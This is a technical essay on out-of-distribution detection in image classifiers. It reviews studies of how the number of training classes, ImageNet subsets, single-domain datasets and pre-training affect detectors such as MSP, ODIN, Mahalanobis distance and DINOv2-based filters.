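If a classifier is trained only on plants and marine animals, it should give a truck a high probability of "others" in both groups, and so a high outlier score. The photograph that fits four breeds of dog gets 0.25 for each breed but close to zero for "others" in the animal group, so ties between similar classes don't make a known image look unfamiliar.

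With 700 images per class, increasing the number of classes from 50 to 1,000 raised MOS's FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants by only 4.76 points, about a ninth of the rise for MSP. MOS limited the rise less when each classifier had 35,000 images in total. On the Places scenes, MSP's FPR95 then rose from 14.45% to 88.02%, and MOS's rose by 38.73 points.

With all 1,000 classes and the full training set, MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97% and almost the same accuracy as the ordinary classifier. Both used the same frozen body, so its features must already have contained the information needed to reject many of these outliers. A good part of the decline with more classes therefore comes from MSP not using that information.

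The choice of groups matters a lot. Huang and Li varied the number of groups and compared groups based on ImageNet's category tree with random groups. The table gives the average FPR95 on all 1,000 classes. MSP's average was 76.96%.

| Number of groups | Groups from the category tree | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.81% | 66.40% |
| 8 | 39.97% | 68.27% |
| 85 | 55.90% | 71.16% |
| 789 | 81.42% | 80.94% |

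With 789 groups for 1,000 classes, most groups contain a single class, and the advantage over MSP is gone.

### The opposite result on ImageNet-O

In a small study, *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from 200 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Its makers selected images that an ImageNet classifier mistook for images of ImageNet classes. Srivastava and colleagues tried to detect them with networks trained on either full ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the 1,000 classes and pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. They write that the switch to Tiny ImageNet "severely impacted" performance and call training on all of ImageNet the most important factor for success.

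Their best result on full ImageNet was an AUROC of 82.18%, from ODIN, a variant of MSP that uses a high temperature and slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, the energy score reached an AUROC of 70.35%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the training classes, because Srivastava and colleagues ran no method on both training sets. The ODIN figure comes from whichever of many combinations of network and settings did best on ImageNet-O itself. The energy score figure comes from a different network, which was first trained on CIFAR-100. A third method, a normalizing flow, estimates how probable an image is without classifying it. Trained on Tiny ImageNet pictures shrunk further to 32 by 32 pixels, it reached about 78%, only 4 points below the best ODIN result.

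Even if the difference is real, it may be compatible with Huang and Li's findings. Their outliers were plants, scenes and textures, which resemble few of ImageNet's classes. Removing 950 classes eliminates most of the accidental matches, and the outliers are easy to tell apart from the classes that remain. The images in ImageNet-O look much more like ImageNet's objects, so rejecting them requires fine distinctions that a network may learn only if it needs them to separate its training classes. Huang and Li's 50-class classifier already had features learned from all 1,000 classes, whereas a network trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet did not.

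Low resolution makes fine distinctions even harder. Huang and Li gave their networks 480-by-480-pixel crops, which have 225 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 image. Shrinking a photograph that much can erase the markings that distinguish an outlier from a similar known object, though a patch of forest would still look very different from a teapot.

ImageNet-O's images were selected because they fooled a network trained on the full 1,000 classes, and they may not fool other networks as badly. If anything, this should have favoured Tiny ImageNet, so weaker features and small pictures are more likely reasons for the poor results. Checking this would require training the same network from scratch on 200 and on 1,000 classes, at one resolution, and testing both versions on near and far outliers.

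### Training on half of the classes

Another design uses the removed classes as the outliers. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained an 18-layer network on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 of the 434 classes in a version of Places. They then tested each network at three levels of difficulty:

- Noise. The outliers are images made of random pixels.
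- Another collection. The outliers for the ImageNet network are scenes from Places, and the other way round. Roady and colleagues removed 18 classes that occur in both.
- Held-out classes. The outliers come from the half of the collection that the network did not train on.

The held-out classes are the hardest to detect because their images come from the same sources as the training images, so a detector can't identify them by a difference in photographic style.

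The table shows the AUROC of three scores for ordinarily trained networks.

| Score | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: other collection | ImageNet: held-out classes | Places: noise | Places: other collection | Places: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 100.0% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

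For MSP and ODIN, detection got worse at each level, as intended. Mahalanobis distance did better on held-out classes than on the other collection, so the order of difficulty isn't the same for every score.

The Places network had fewer than half as many classes as the ImageNet network, yet MSP worked worse for it at all three levels. Its accuracy was also much lower (55.06% versus 78.04%). Roady and colleagues connect detection with accuracy, having found that the two rose and fell together when they varied the depth and width of their ImageNet networks. Having fewer classes therefore doesn't guarantee good detection if the classes are hard to tell apart.

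This design tests how well a network recognises objects from a new class as unfamiliar, provided it never saw them in an earlier round of training. It can't show whether training on more classes would have helped. A network trained on all 1,000 classes leaves none to hold out, so we can't compare it with the 500-class network.

### How a subset distorts detection results

Researchers often report results on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 of the 1,000 classes. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both ImageNet-100 and the full set. It compares several ways of adapting CLIP, the network pre-trained on captioned images, to a list of classes using a few labelled pictures of each. The outliers are the four collections that Huang and Li used. The table shows average results with four pictures per class. Mambo is the paper's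 proposed method.

| Method | FPR95, 1,000 classes | FPR95, 100 classes | AUROC, 1,000 classes | AUROC, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 29.41% | 16.48% | 93.05% | 96.66% |
| Local-Prompt | 27.45% | 16.28% | 93.71% | 96.98% |
| Mambo | 26.65% | 14.63% | 93.32% | 97.07% |

Every method accepts far fewer outliers with 100 classes than with the full set, although the methods, the network and the outliers are the same. So detectors that work quite differently from the ones Huang and Li tested in 2021 also score better when they have fewer classes to match, and a result on ImageNet-100 is a poor guide to how a detector would do on the full set.

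A second source of distortion is pre-training that may have included the removed classes. Cai and colleagues keep the body of CLIP frozen, so their 100-class detector uses features learned from captioned images, which can include objects from the other 900 classes. Like Huang and Li's experiment, theirs shortens the list of classes without narrowing what the network has learned. The problem would be more serious if the removed classes served as outliers, as in the half-the-classes design, because a body pre-trained on all 1,000 classes would already have been trained to recognise the objects that are supposed to be new to it.

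#### Easier outliers

How hard an outlier is to detect depends on which classes it could be mistaken for. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) built a test that groups outlier classes by difficulty. They took classes from a larger version of ImageNet and removed any that overlapped with the standard 1,000. For each classifier, they computed the average confidence on 150 images of every remaining class. A high average means that the classifier tends to mistake the class for one it was trained on. They sorted the classes by this average and picked 11 groups of 1,000, from the easiest to the hardest, then measured detection on 50 other images per class.

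Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on outliers of increasing difficulty. Every classifier got worse at detecting them with each level, and detection was close to chance at the hardest level, so the choice of outliers alone can make a detector look excellent or nearly useless. They argue that most studies use outliers that look little like the training images, which makes detectors seem better than they are.

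Some of the hardest outliers closely resemble an ImageNet class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which are an ImageNet class. A random subset of 100 classes has a 90% chance of leaving out monarchs, the viceroy's closest match. The same outlier set may therefore be hard for a classifier trained on all of ImageNet but easy for one trained on a subset.

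Most other outlier classes were hard for some classifiers and easy for others, and most of them appeared at each level of difficulty for at least one classifier. So researchers can't assume that images selected with one network, as in ImageNet-O, are equally hard for a network trained on other classes.

The hardest levels may also contain mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that the outliers of Galil and colleagues include a class called "basin", and many of its pictures are impossible to tell apart from those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class. Labeling such a basin as a lakeside is hardly an error. For their own set of outliers, Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another 6 hours removing doubtful images.

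They also point out that what counts as an outlier is less clear when there are few classes. Suppose a classifier is trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to separate dogs from vehicles, or only animals from vehicles. A cat is an outlier according to the labels, but a classifier that learned the second distinction would treat it as another animal. A classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes has to tell cats from dogs, which reduces this ambiguity.

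#### Luck in which classes are kept

A random subset of classes can be easy or hard by chance. There are about $5 \times 10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, according to *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). In an experiment on handwritten digits, its authors split the digits into known and unknown ones in five ways and trained 100 networks for each split from different random starting values. The AUROC of MSP differed between the splits. It also varied widely within a single split, so they doubt that the usual five training runs give a reliable estimate.

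Swapping one known class for another matters more with only ten digits than with 100 ImageNet classes, where differences between classes partly average out. Huang and Li also tested ten different class counts, and a lucky choice of classes could hardly explain a rise of 60 points, though it could more easily explain a difference of a point or two between methods.

Studies use the name "ImageNet-100" for different sets of classes. *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (2024) describes two versions, each drawn at random from the 1,000 classes, that have no class in common. Cai and colleagues take their classes from the same earlier work as the first version. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), a study of how well learned features transfer to new tasks, uses another list. Two results on "ImageNet-100"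 may therefore come from different classes, as well as any differences in the networks.

#### Rankings that do not carry over

Testing on a subset can inflate the figures, and in the tests by Roady and colleagues it also didn't show which method is best. ODIN was the best of the three scores in the table for all the ImageNet tests, but on held-out Places classes it fell below chance and Mahalanobis distance came first. The researchers had tuned each method's settings on noise images to avoid favouring any of the real outliers, and this may have suited some methods better than others.

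The ranking of the CLIP-based methods also changed slightly. By AUROC, Local-Prompt was ahead of Mambo with 1,000 classes but 0.09 points behind it with 100, a gap much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When Cai and colleagues used 16 pictures per class on full ImageNet, Local-Prompt led on both measures, which the ImageNet-100 results alone would not have shown.

A method's advantage over MSP can also disappear when the training classes stay the same and only the outliers change. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky averaged results over 13 networks trained on full ImageNet. On OpenImage-O, whose outliers come from a different source of photographs, the ASH-B method had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for MSP. On their own set of outliers, which come from the same source as ImageNet, ASH-B had 79.5% and MSP 79.8%. The best of the nine methods they tested beat MSP by less than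 one point on this second set.

They attribute much of the earlier advantage to covariate shift, which strongly affects the newer methods. In one example, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier's confidence hardly changed, at 98%, and was still higher than its confidence for 95.3% of the outliers. Two of the newer scores ranked the ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the outliers before the zoom, but only about 61% afterward.

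Training with example outliers shows a similar pattern. Roady and colleagues trained a version of their ImageNet network to make low-confidence predictions on scenes from Places. This raised MSP's AUROC from 82.3% to 91.0% when the test outliers were also scenes from Places, but only from 78.5% to 79.5% when they were held-out ImageNet classes.

Comparisons between networks seem to depend less on the choice of outliers than comparisons between scores do. Galil and colleagues found that, for a fixed score, the classifiers that did best at one level of difficulty tended to do best at the others. Replacing MSP with ODIN helped some classifiers and harmed others, and the effect depended on the level. For the best classifier they tested, ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and by 9% at the hardest. They varied the outliers but not the training classes, so we don't know whether the ranking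 of networks would be as stable if each had been trained on only 100 of the 1,000 classes.

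## Classifiers trained on images of a single domain

Even a small random sample of ImageNet classes includes animals, tools and vehicles, photographed in many settings. Many classifiers in practical use are trained on far less varied images. A pathology classifier may be trained only on tissue slides, and a land-use classifier only on one satellite's images. Yang and colleagues found that, with such classifiers, common detectors often miss inputs that look nothing like the training images, such as handwritten digits. They attribute these failures to the narrowness of the training data.

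Their benchmark, Domain Bench, contains 11 single-domain datasets: colon pathology, kidney tissue, satellite images, plant diseases, butterflies, rocks, food, clothing, waste, playing cards and yoga poses. For each one, they held out about a third of the classes as in-domain outliers and trained on the rest. They repeated this five times with different random choices of classes. The out-of-domain outliers came from eight other collections: one each of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays, and three of small everyday photographs.

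Yang and colleagues got most of their results from two networks pre-trained on broad image collections, which they fine-tuned on each narrow dataset. The networks were ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, a general-purpose network from Meta trained on a large and varied collection of unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a contrastive method, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other images apart.

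FPR95 in this section is the share of known images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of outliers.

### Digits and scenes shown to a tissue classifier

For the colon classifier built on ResNet-50, MSP had an FPR95 of 53.0% on out-of-domain outliers. To catch 95% of these outliers, a hospital would also have to set aside about half of its ordinary slides.

The 53.0% is an average over the eight collections, and the figure varied widely among them. It was 3.3% for chest X-rays, 38.2% for handwritten digits and 96.1% for textures. One possible reason is that close-up photographs of textures look more like tissue than X-rays do. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for digits alone, but its detailed results contradict this.

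The table shows FPR95 for the ResNet-50 classifiers, with in-domain outliers first and out-of-domain outliers second. The averages exclude the rock dataset, whose results differ from the others. The last two rows use DINOv2 without fine-tuning, either alone or as a filter in front of the classifier.

| Detector | Colon | Satellite | Food | Kidney tissue | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
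| MSP | 59.1 / 53.0% | 41.3 / 49.8% | 74.9 / 63.7% | 84.2 / 76.6% | 61.8 / 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8 / 12.5% | 51.4 / 13.7% | 76.8 / 52.1% | 91.4 / 3.8% | 59.9 / 16.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 40.0 / 13.2% | 48.4 / 31.3% | 73.3 / 62.7% | 92.6 / 31.6% | 64.4 / 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in untouched DINOv2 | 67.4 / 0.0% | 69.1 / 0.3% | 80.0 / 0.6% | 89.3 / 0.0% | 79.7 / 0.9% |
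| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 41.5 / 0.2% | 49.6 / 1.5% | 73.5 / 2.3% | 92.2 / 0.4% | 64.3 / 2.5% |

On average, out-of-domain outliers were still easier to detect than in-domain ones, with an FPR95 of 38.9% against 61.8% for MSP, so the results are surprising mainly because they caused so many errors at all. With the satellite classifier, however, MSP was worse at detecting digits and scenes than unseen kinds of land.

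By contrast, DINOv2 without fine-tuning produced features that separated colon slides from foreign images almost perfectly, but its FPR95 on unseen types of colon tissue was 67.4%, worse than any of the fine-tuned ResNet-50's three scores.

### A filter in front of the detector

Yang and colleagues combine the two networks in a two-stage detector:

1. They pass all training images through the untouched DINOv2 and measure each one's distance to its 50th-nearest training image.
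2. They set a threshold that 99% of the training images stay below.
3. If a new image lies beyond the threshold, the filter rejects it as out-of-domain.
4. Otherwise the image goes on to an ordinary detector, which uses the features or logits of the fine-tuned classifier.

They chose a filter instead of averaging the two scores because each network performs poorly on the other's task, so an average would be less reliable than the better score alone.

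With nearest-neighbour distance as the second stage, the filter cut the average FPR95 on out-of-domain outliers from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the in-domain figure almost unchanged. Out-of-domain detection improved on every dataset and in all five draws of held-out classes. The gain was even larger for ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. On colon slides, the filter reduced ReAct's FPR95 from 61.2% to 0.7%.

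On food, the FPR95 for foreign images was 2.3% with nearest neighbours as the second stage but 39.1% with Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't fit this description of the filter. If the filter rejects digits outright, the choice of second stage should hardly matter for them. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the images the filter rejected did not always get a higher outlier score than those it let through.

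The filter works, but a second network with good features could help a classifier trained on any kind of data, so this result alone doesn't show why the classifier needed a filter.

### Why training may discard what all images share

In Yang and colleagues' explanation, training rewards a classifier for learning a feature only if the feature raises the probability of the correct label. Suppose every training image is a satellite picture, and the classes are kinds of land. A feature that recognises satellite pictures would be present in every image, so it wouldn't help to tell a residential area from an industrial one, and training wouldn't reward it. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, even favours dropping it.

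The network's features measure only how one kind of land differs from another. If it is given a handwritten digit, the strokes may produce the same feature values as a road or a field, and the classifier has no other features that would identify the image as unfamiliar.

In a multi-domain dataset such as CIFAR-10, the setting of a photograph helps predict its class, since open sky is more likely behind an airplane than behind a frog. Learning to recognise settings therefore makes a network more accurate, and the same features can later help it detect unfamiliar images.

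Yang and colleagues call the loss of this information domain feature collapse and prove a theorem about it. They split an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of the class features. The network turns $x$ into a representation $z$. The theorem concerns a representation that keeps everything $x$ reveals about the label and, subject to that, minimises

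$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The first term penalises a representation for storing information about the image, and the second rewards it for storing information about the label. The theorem states that $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so the representation contains no information about the domain features.

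The proof comes down to counting bits. Every representation that keeps all the label information has the same second term, so only the first can differ. Since $z$ is computed from $x$ without randomness, the first term equals the entropy $H(z)$, the number of bits needed to store $z$. Information about independent features adds up, which gives

$$H(z) \ge H(y) + I(x_d; z)$$

The smallest possible value is $H(y)$, reached only when the last term is zero. With four equally common kinds of land, the label takes two bits. If the representation also recorded whether the picture was bright or dark, and brightness was unrelated to the class, it would need up to one more bit, which would not help predict the class.

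### What the theorem leaves open

The assumptions are strong. In real data, domain and class features overlap. For example, the colours that separate a forest from a river also help to separate a satellite picture from a black-and-white digit. Real networks also don't compress their inputs to the minimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem also doesn't establish the conclusion about detection, because it counts bits only over the training images. It rules out storing domain features that vary among those images, such as brightness in the example. But a feature with the same value for every satellite picture takes zero bits to store, however much it would change for a digit. A network could keep such a feature, satisfy the theorem exactly and still detect digits perfectly.

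Closing this gap requires an assumption about how networks treat directions that training never uses. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a March 2026 follow-up by the same five researchers, supplies one for a linear network with two classes. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Training includes a penalty on the weights. Any weight that responds to a direction perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best network has none. If a foreign image differs from a known one only in perpendicular directions, the network gives both the same features.

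In this example, the classifier loses its sensitivity to foreign images because of the penalty, not because of a shortage of bits. A deep network pre-trained on ImageNet starts with many features that respond to digits and textures, and fine-tuning with a mild penalty may preserve some of them.

Yang and colleagues cover such partial collapse with Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest possible error rate. Suppose half of the inputs are known and half are unfamiliar. Telling them apart perfectly takes one bit per input. If the features carry only 0.1 bits about the difference, any detector that uses them must be wrong on at least 31.6% of inputs.

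The reverse doesn't hold, because a detector can perform badly even when the features contain domain information. For the kidney tissue classifier, MSP had an FPR95 of 76.6% on out-of-domain outliers, while Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network's features, had 3.8%. Those features must still contain a good deal of domain information, which was lost only when the network computed its confidence from them. Yang and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure $I(x_d; z)$ directly.

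### Features squeezed into a few directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* restates the argument in terms of geometry, which can be measured. It starts from the covariance matrix of the features, the record of how they vary together, and splits it into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

The first part describes how the class means differ from one another, and the second describes how images differ from the mean of their own class. The means of $C$ classes can differ in at most $C - 1$ directions, which the paper calls the class subspace. If training removes nearly all variation within classes, as long training tends to do, almost all the remaining variation lies in this subspace. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with six classes more than 2,000 directions would contain almost no variation.

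Effective rank measures how far this has gone. It has the same formula as the Vendi score that Ba and colleagues used, applied to the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Each $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in one direction. The effective rank is 2 if two directions share the variation equally, and falls to 1.4 if one of them has 90% of it.

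The researchers computed effective rank for ResNet-50 classifiers on eight of their datasets. On six, it was close to the number of training classes, a state they call domain-sensitivity collapse. For example, it was 5.2 for colon slides with six classes and 65.3 for food with 67.

In their argument about detection scores, they split an image's features into a part inside the class subspace and a remainder outside it. If the remainder is tiny for both known and foreign images, and foreign images resemble known ones inside the subspace, then the distance from a foreign image to its nearest training images looks ordinary, because the remainder adds almost nothing to it.

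Mahalanobis distance should do better, since it divides each squared deviation by the normal variance in its direction. But the calculation needs a small constant added to each variance to keep the division stable. If the normal variance in one direction is 0.0001 and a foreign image deviates by 0.03, that direction adds 0.0009 / 0.0001 = 9 to the distance. With a constant of 0.01, it adds only about 0.09.

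MSP and the energy score fail for a different reason. Both are computed from the logits, which the last layer produces by multiplying the features by a weight matrix. After long training, those weights lie almost entirely in the class subspace, so the part of the features outside it is multiplied by nearly zero. Any sign of a foreign image in that part therefore has almost no effect on the logits.

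The measurements support only part of the geometric account. Foreign images had a larger average remainder than known ones in all 10 runs on the rock and waste datasets and in 28 of 30 runs on the others. This matches one of the paper's predictions but conflicts with the argument about distances, which requires the remainder to be equally tiny for both. Scores that can use the remainder did much better. Across the eight datasets, the average FPR95 on out-of-domain outliers was 25.55% for Mahalanobis distance and 51.31% for MSP. The geometric account therefore explains the failure of MSP better than that of the distances.

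### Teacher-Guided Training

If the lost directions are the problem, restoring them should help. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes to do this during training, using an untouched DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, subtracts their average over the training set, and removes the directions in which the class means differ. An extra output of the classifier has to predict what is left. The loss is

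$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TGT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss and the second grows with the angle between the prediction and the target. After training, developers discard the teacher and the extra output, so the finished classifier is no slower than before.

Subtracting the average removes whatever all training images share, so the classifier doesn't directly learn what distinguishes satellite pictures from other images. It learns how images within a class differ, for example in texture or lighting, which requires a wider range of features. Some of these features apparently also respond to unfamiliar images.

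The paper reports large average gains for ResNet-50 on out-of-domain outliers. FPR95 fell by 11.61 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 points for ViM (which combines the logits with the size of the remainder) and 12.87 points for nearest-neighbour distance. On in-domain outliers, FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance fell by 11.05 points, but at 59.07% it is still poor.

Some of these figures are inconsistent with others in the paper. Its table of averages shows nearest-neighbour distance going from 34.98% to 22.71%, a drop of 12.27 points. For Mahalanobis distance, averaging the results for the eight separate datasets gives a drop from 22.5% to 15.6%, or 6.9 points instead of 11.61. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size is uncertain.

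The gains were also uneven. On clothing, the new training worsened MSP's FPR95 from 19.7% to 53.7%. The researchers suggest that spreading the features over more directions can weaken confidence scores that had separated the images well. When DINOv2 replaced ResNet-50 as the classifier, Mahalanobis distance improved by less than one point, perhaps because the student and teacher were then nearly the same network.

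Detection also did not consistently improve as effective rank rose. On yoga images, the effective rank went from 4.5 to 47.0, yet the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance got slightly worse, from 30.2% to 31.7%. On waste images, the average effective rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9. A chart in the paper shows detection and effective rank rising together, but it covers five of the eight datasets and omits yoga. Accuracy also changed, by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, which could explain part of the better detection on those two datasets.

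### The rock dataset

Two of the eight datasets, waste and rocks, kept an effective rank far above their number of classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* treats them as natural controls, because images within their classes vary so much that training can't bring their features close together. If collapse harms detection, classifiers trained on these two datasets should detect foreign images more easily. The table compares the datasets by the FPR95 of ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classifiers on out-of-domain outliers.

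| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Accuracy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 5.2 | 99.7% | 53% | 13% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 98.4% | 20% | 6% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.9% | 64% | 52% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 78.9% | 77% | 4% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 84.8% | 35% | 30% |
| Satellite | 7 | 8.1 | 99.3% | 50% | 14% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 90.0% | 35% | 14% |
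| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 66.5% | 71% | 47% |

Rocks had by far the mildest collapse but the second-worst detection with either score. Clothing had one of the most severe collapses, yet the best result for MSP. The theory correctly predicts which datasets keep a high effective rank, but in these results effective rank doesn't predict how well a detector works.

Differences in accuracy explain MSP's results somewhat better. The classifiers for food, rocks and kidney tissue were the least accurate, and MSP did worst on the same three. Low accuracy weakens MSP with or without any collapse, as Roady and colleagues' results for Places also suggested. But it can't explain everything, since MSP had an FPR95 of 53% with the colon classifier, which was almost perfectly accurate.

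The rock dataset is also unusual because it had only 1,245 training images and mixes close-ups of minerals with pictures of whole rock formations and a kitchen with a marble countertop. Yang and colleagues question whether it counts as a single domain.

This variety also made their filter less effective. A handful of unusual training images lie so far from the others in DINOv2's features that they raised the threshold for rocks to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon slides, and many foreign images fell below it. Nearest-neighbour distance, applied after the filter, still had an FPR95 of 52.5%. Letting the filter reject 2% of the training images instead of 1% lowered this to 27.9%. Nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2's features, with no cut-off fixed in advance, had an FPR95 of only 6.6%, so the features could separate rocks from foreign images quite well despite the poor threshold.

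### The missing multi-domain comparison

Neither paper trains a classifier on a multi-domain dataset of the same size and tests it against the same outliers, so it isn't clear that the single domain causes the errors. The datasets also differ from standard benchmarks in number of images, resolution and classifier accuracy. A fair test could compare a classifier trained on the satellite dataset with one trained on seven classes of everyday photographs, using the same number of images, resolution and training recipe, and measure how often each classifier's detector misses digits and X-rays.

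Huang and Li's results with all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed that broad training data doesn't guarantee good detection by MSP. But their outliers were more similar to ImageNet's pictures than digits are to tissue slides, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no classifier trained only on known classes, whatever they are, can be expected to identify outliers. If they are right, single-domain training is an extreme case of a general problem.

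The best evidence for the papers' view comes from comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on the narrow datasets. Fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on out-of-domain outliers from 0.9% to 25.4%, but lowered its FPR95 on in-domain outliers from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network and the outliers were the same, so fine-tuning must have damaged the features that distinguish out-of-domain images. Fine-tuning on varied data may do the same, though, and only a multi-domain version of the experiment could show whether narrowness made the damage worse.

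The fine-tuned classifiers had also all been pre-trained on broad data, so none of them had seen only one domain. This pre-training didn't prevent the errors. With nearest-neighbour distance, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 25.8%, compared with 32.9% for the one trained from scratch, but the two also differed in their training method.

Other research suggests that squeezing features together can improve detection rather than harm it. In neural collapse, the extreme form of this squeezing, the features of each class shrink to a single point and the points spread out evenly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan report in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that stronger neural collapse improves outlier detection but makes networks generalise less well. The detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* relies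 on this geometry. It checks how closely an input's features align with the weights of a class and how far they lie from the origin, since the features of outliers tend to lie closer to it.

Both findings could be true. When classes form tight clusters, an outlier is easy to detect if its features fall between the clusters, but hard to detect if the network places it inside one. Which happens may depend on how much the outlier resembles a known class in the few features the network has kept. On the single-domain datasets, the detector based on neural collapse had an average FPR95 of 44.77% for foreign images, which was better than MSP but much worse than Mahalanobis distance.

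Neither single-domain paper measures calibration. A well-calibrated classifier can still miss outliers, so the detection results don't show whether narrow training makes a classifier's confidence on known images less reliable.

### Pooling several medical datasets

Combining several image domains to broaden the training data can worsen detection of unfamiliar inputs, as Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) found with medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*.

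Their detector is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and needs no class labels. They add noise to an image in five steps and record how the network would correct it at each step. The image's score combines the size of these corrections with how they change from step to step. They then compare this score with the scores of known images they set aside. The set-aside images define what counts as known, so one network can serve several datasets, and they could change its training images without changing that definition.

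Networks with different training data were tested on images of blood cells and on chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The outliers were images from classes left out of the known set, such as X-rays showing pneumonia when the known X-rays came from healthy patients. The table shows AUROC.

| Training images | Blood cells | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 45.6% |
| Blood cells | 88.6% | 73.8% |
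| One large medical dataset of another kind | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| All colour datasets in the collection, pooled | 77.5% | not tested |
| All greyscale datasets in the collection, pooled | not tested | 59.7% |

For blood cells, the large dataset was PathMNIST, the source of Yang and colleagues' colon slides. Training on about 90,000 colon slides worked slightly better than training on blood cells. Pooling all the colour datasets lowered AUROC by 11 points compared with training on blood cells alone. For pneumonia, training on the pooled greyscale images did 27 points worse than training on the single large dataset. (The paper's table lists that dataset as PathMNIST, but according to the text, the greyscale tests used a kidney tissue dataset.)

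Abdi and colleagues suspect that these drops occur because mixing dissimilar images blurs small differences in how the network corrects noise, and the score depends on those differences. They recommend training on a large dataset of similar images. A shortage of images can't easily explain the drops, since a pooled dataset is larger than any of its parts. Size did matter within one kind of image, though. A network trained only on blood cell images needed about 10,000 of them to approach the performance of the one trained on colon slides.

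The evidence is thin, with two test datasets and one pooled network for each. The networks also weren't trained to classify, so a classifier might be affected differently by the same mixture of data. The outliers were all held-out classes from the same dataset, a kind on which the very broadly trained DINOv2 also did badly. Abdi and colleagues don't report results for images from an entirely different domain, where Yang and colleagues found broad training most useful.

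## ImageNet pre-training before training on a small dataset

Abdi and colleagues trained one network on a mix of several datasets. Developers more often pre-train on a broad collection such as ImageNet, then fine-tune on the small dataset for their task.

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch could match the accuracy of pre-trained ones if trained for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2019 that pre-training improves calibration and outlier detection even where it hardly affects accuracy.

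### Wide ResNets with and without pre-training

Hendrycks and colleagues used a 40-layer Wide ResNet, which has more features per layer than an ordinary ResNet. They trained one group of networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. They pre-trained the other group for 100 passes through ImageNet, with its images shrunk to the size of those in the small dataset, and then fine-tuned every layer on the small dataset.

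The outlier score was MSP, and each AUROC below is an average over eight sets of outliers and five training runs. Both calibration errors measure the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but RMS error squares the gaps and average error does not. Each cell gives the result without pre-training, then the result with it.

| Dataset | AUROC | RMS error (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
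| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% → 94.5% | 6.4 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% → 83.1% | 13.3 → 3.6 | 10.3 → 2.5 |
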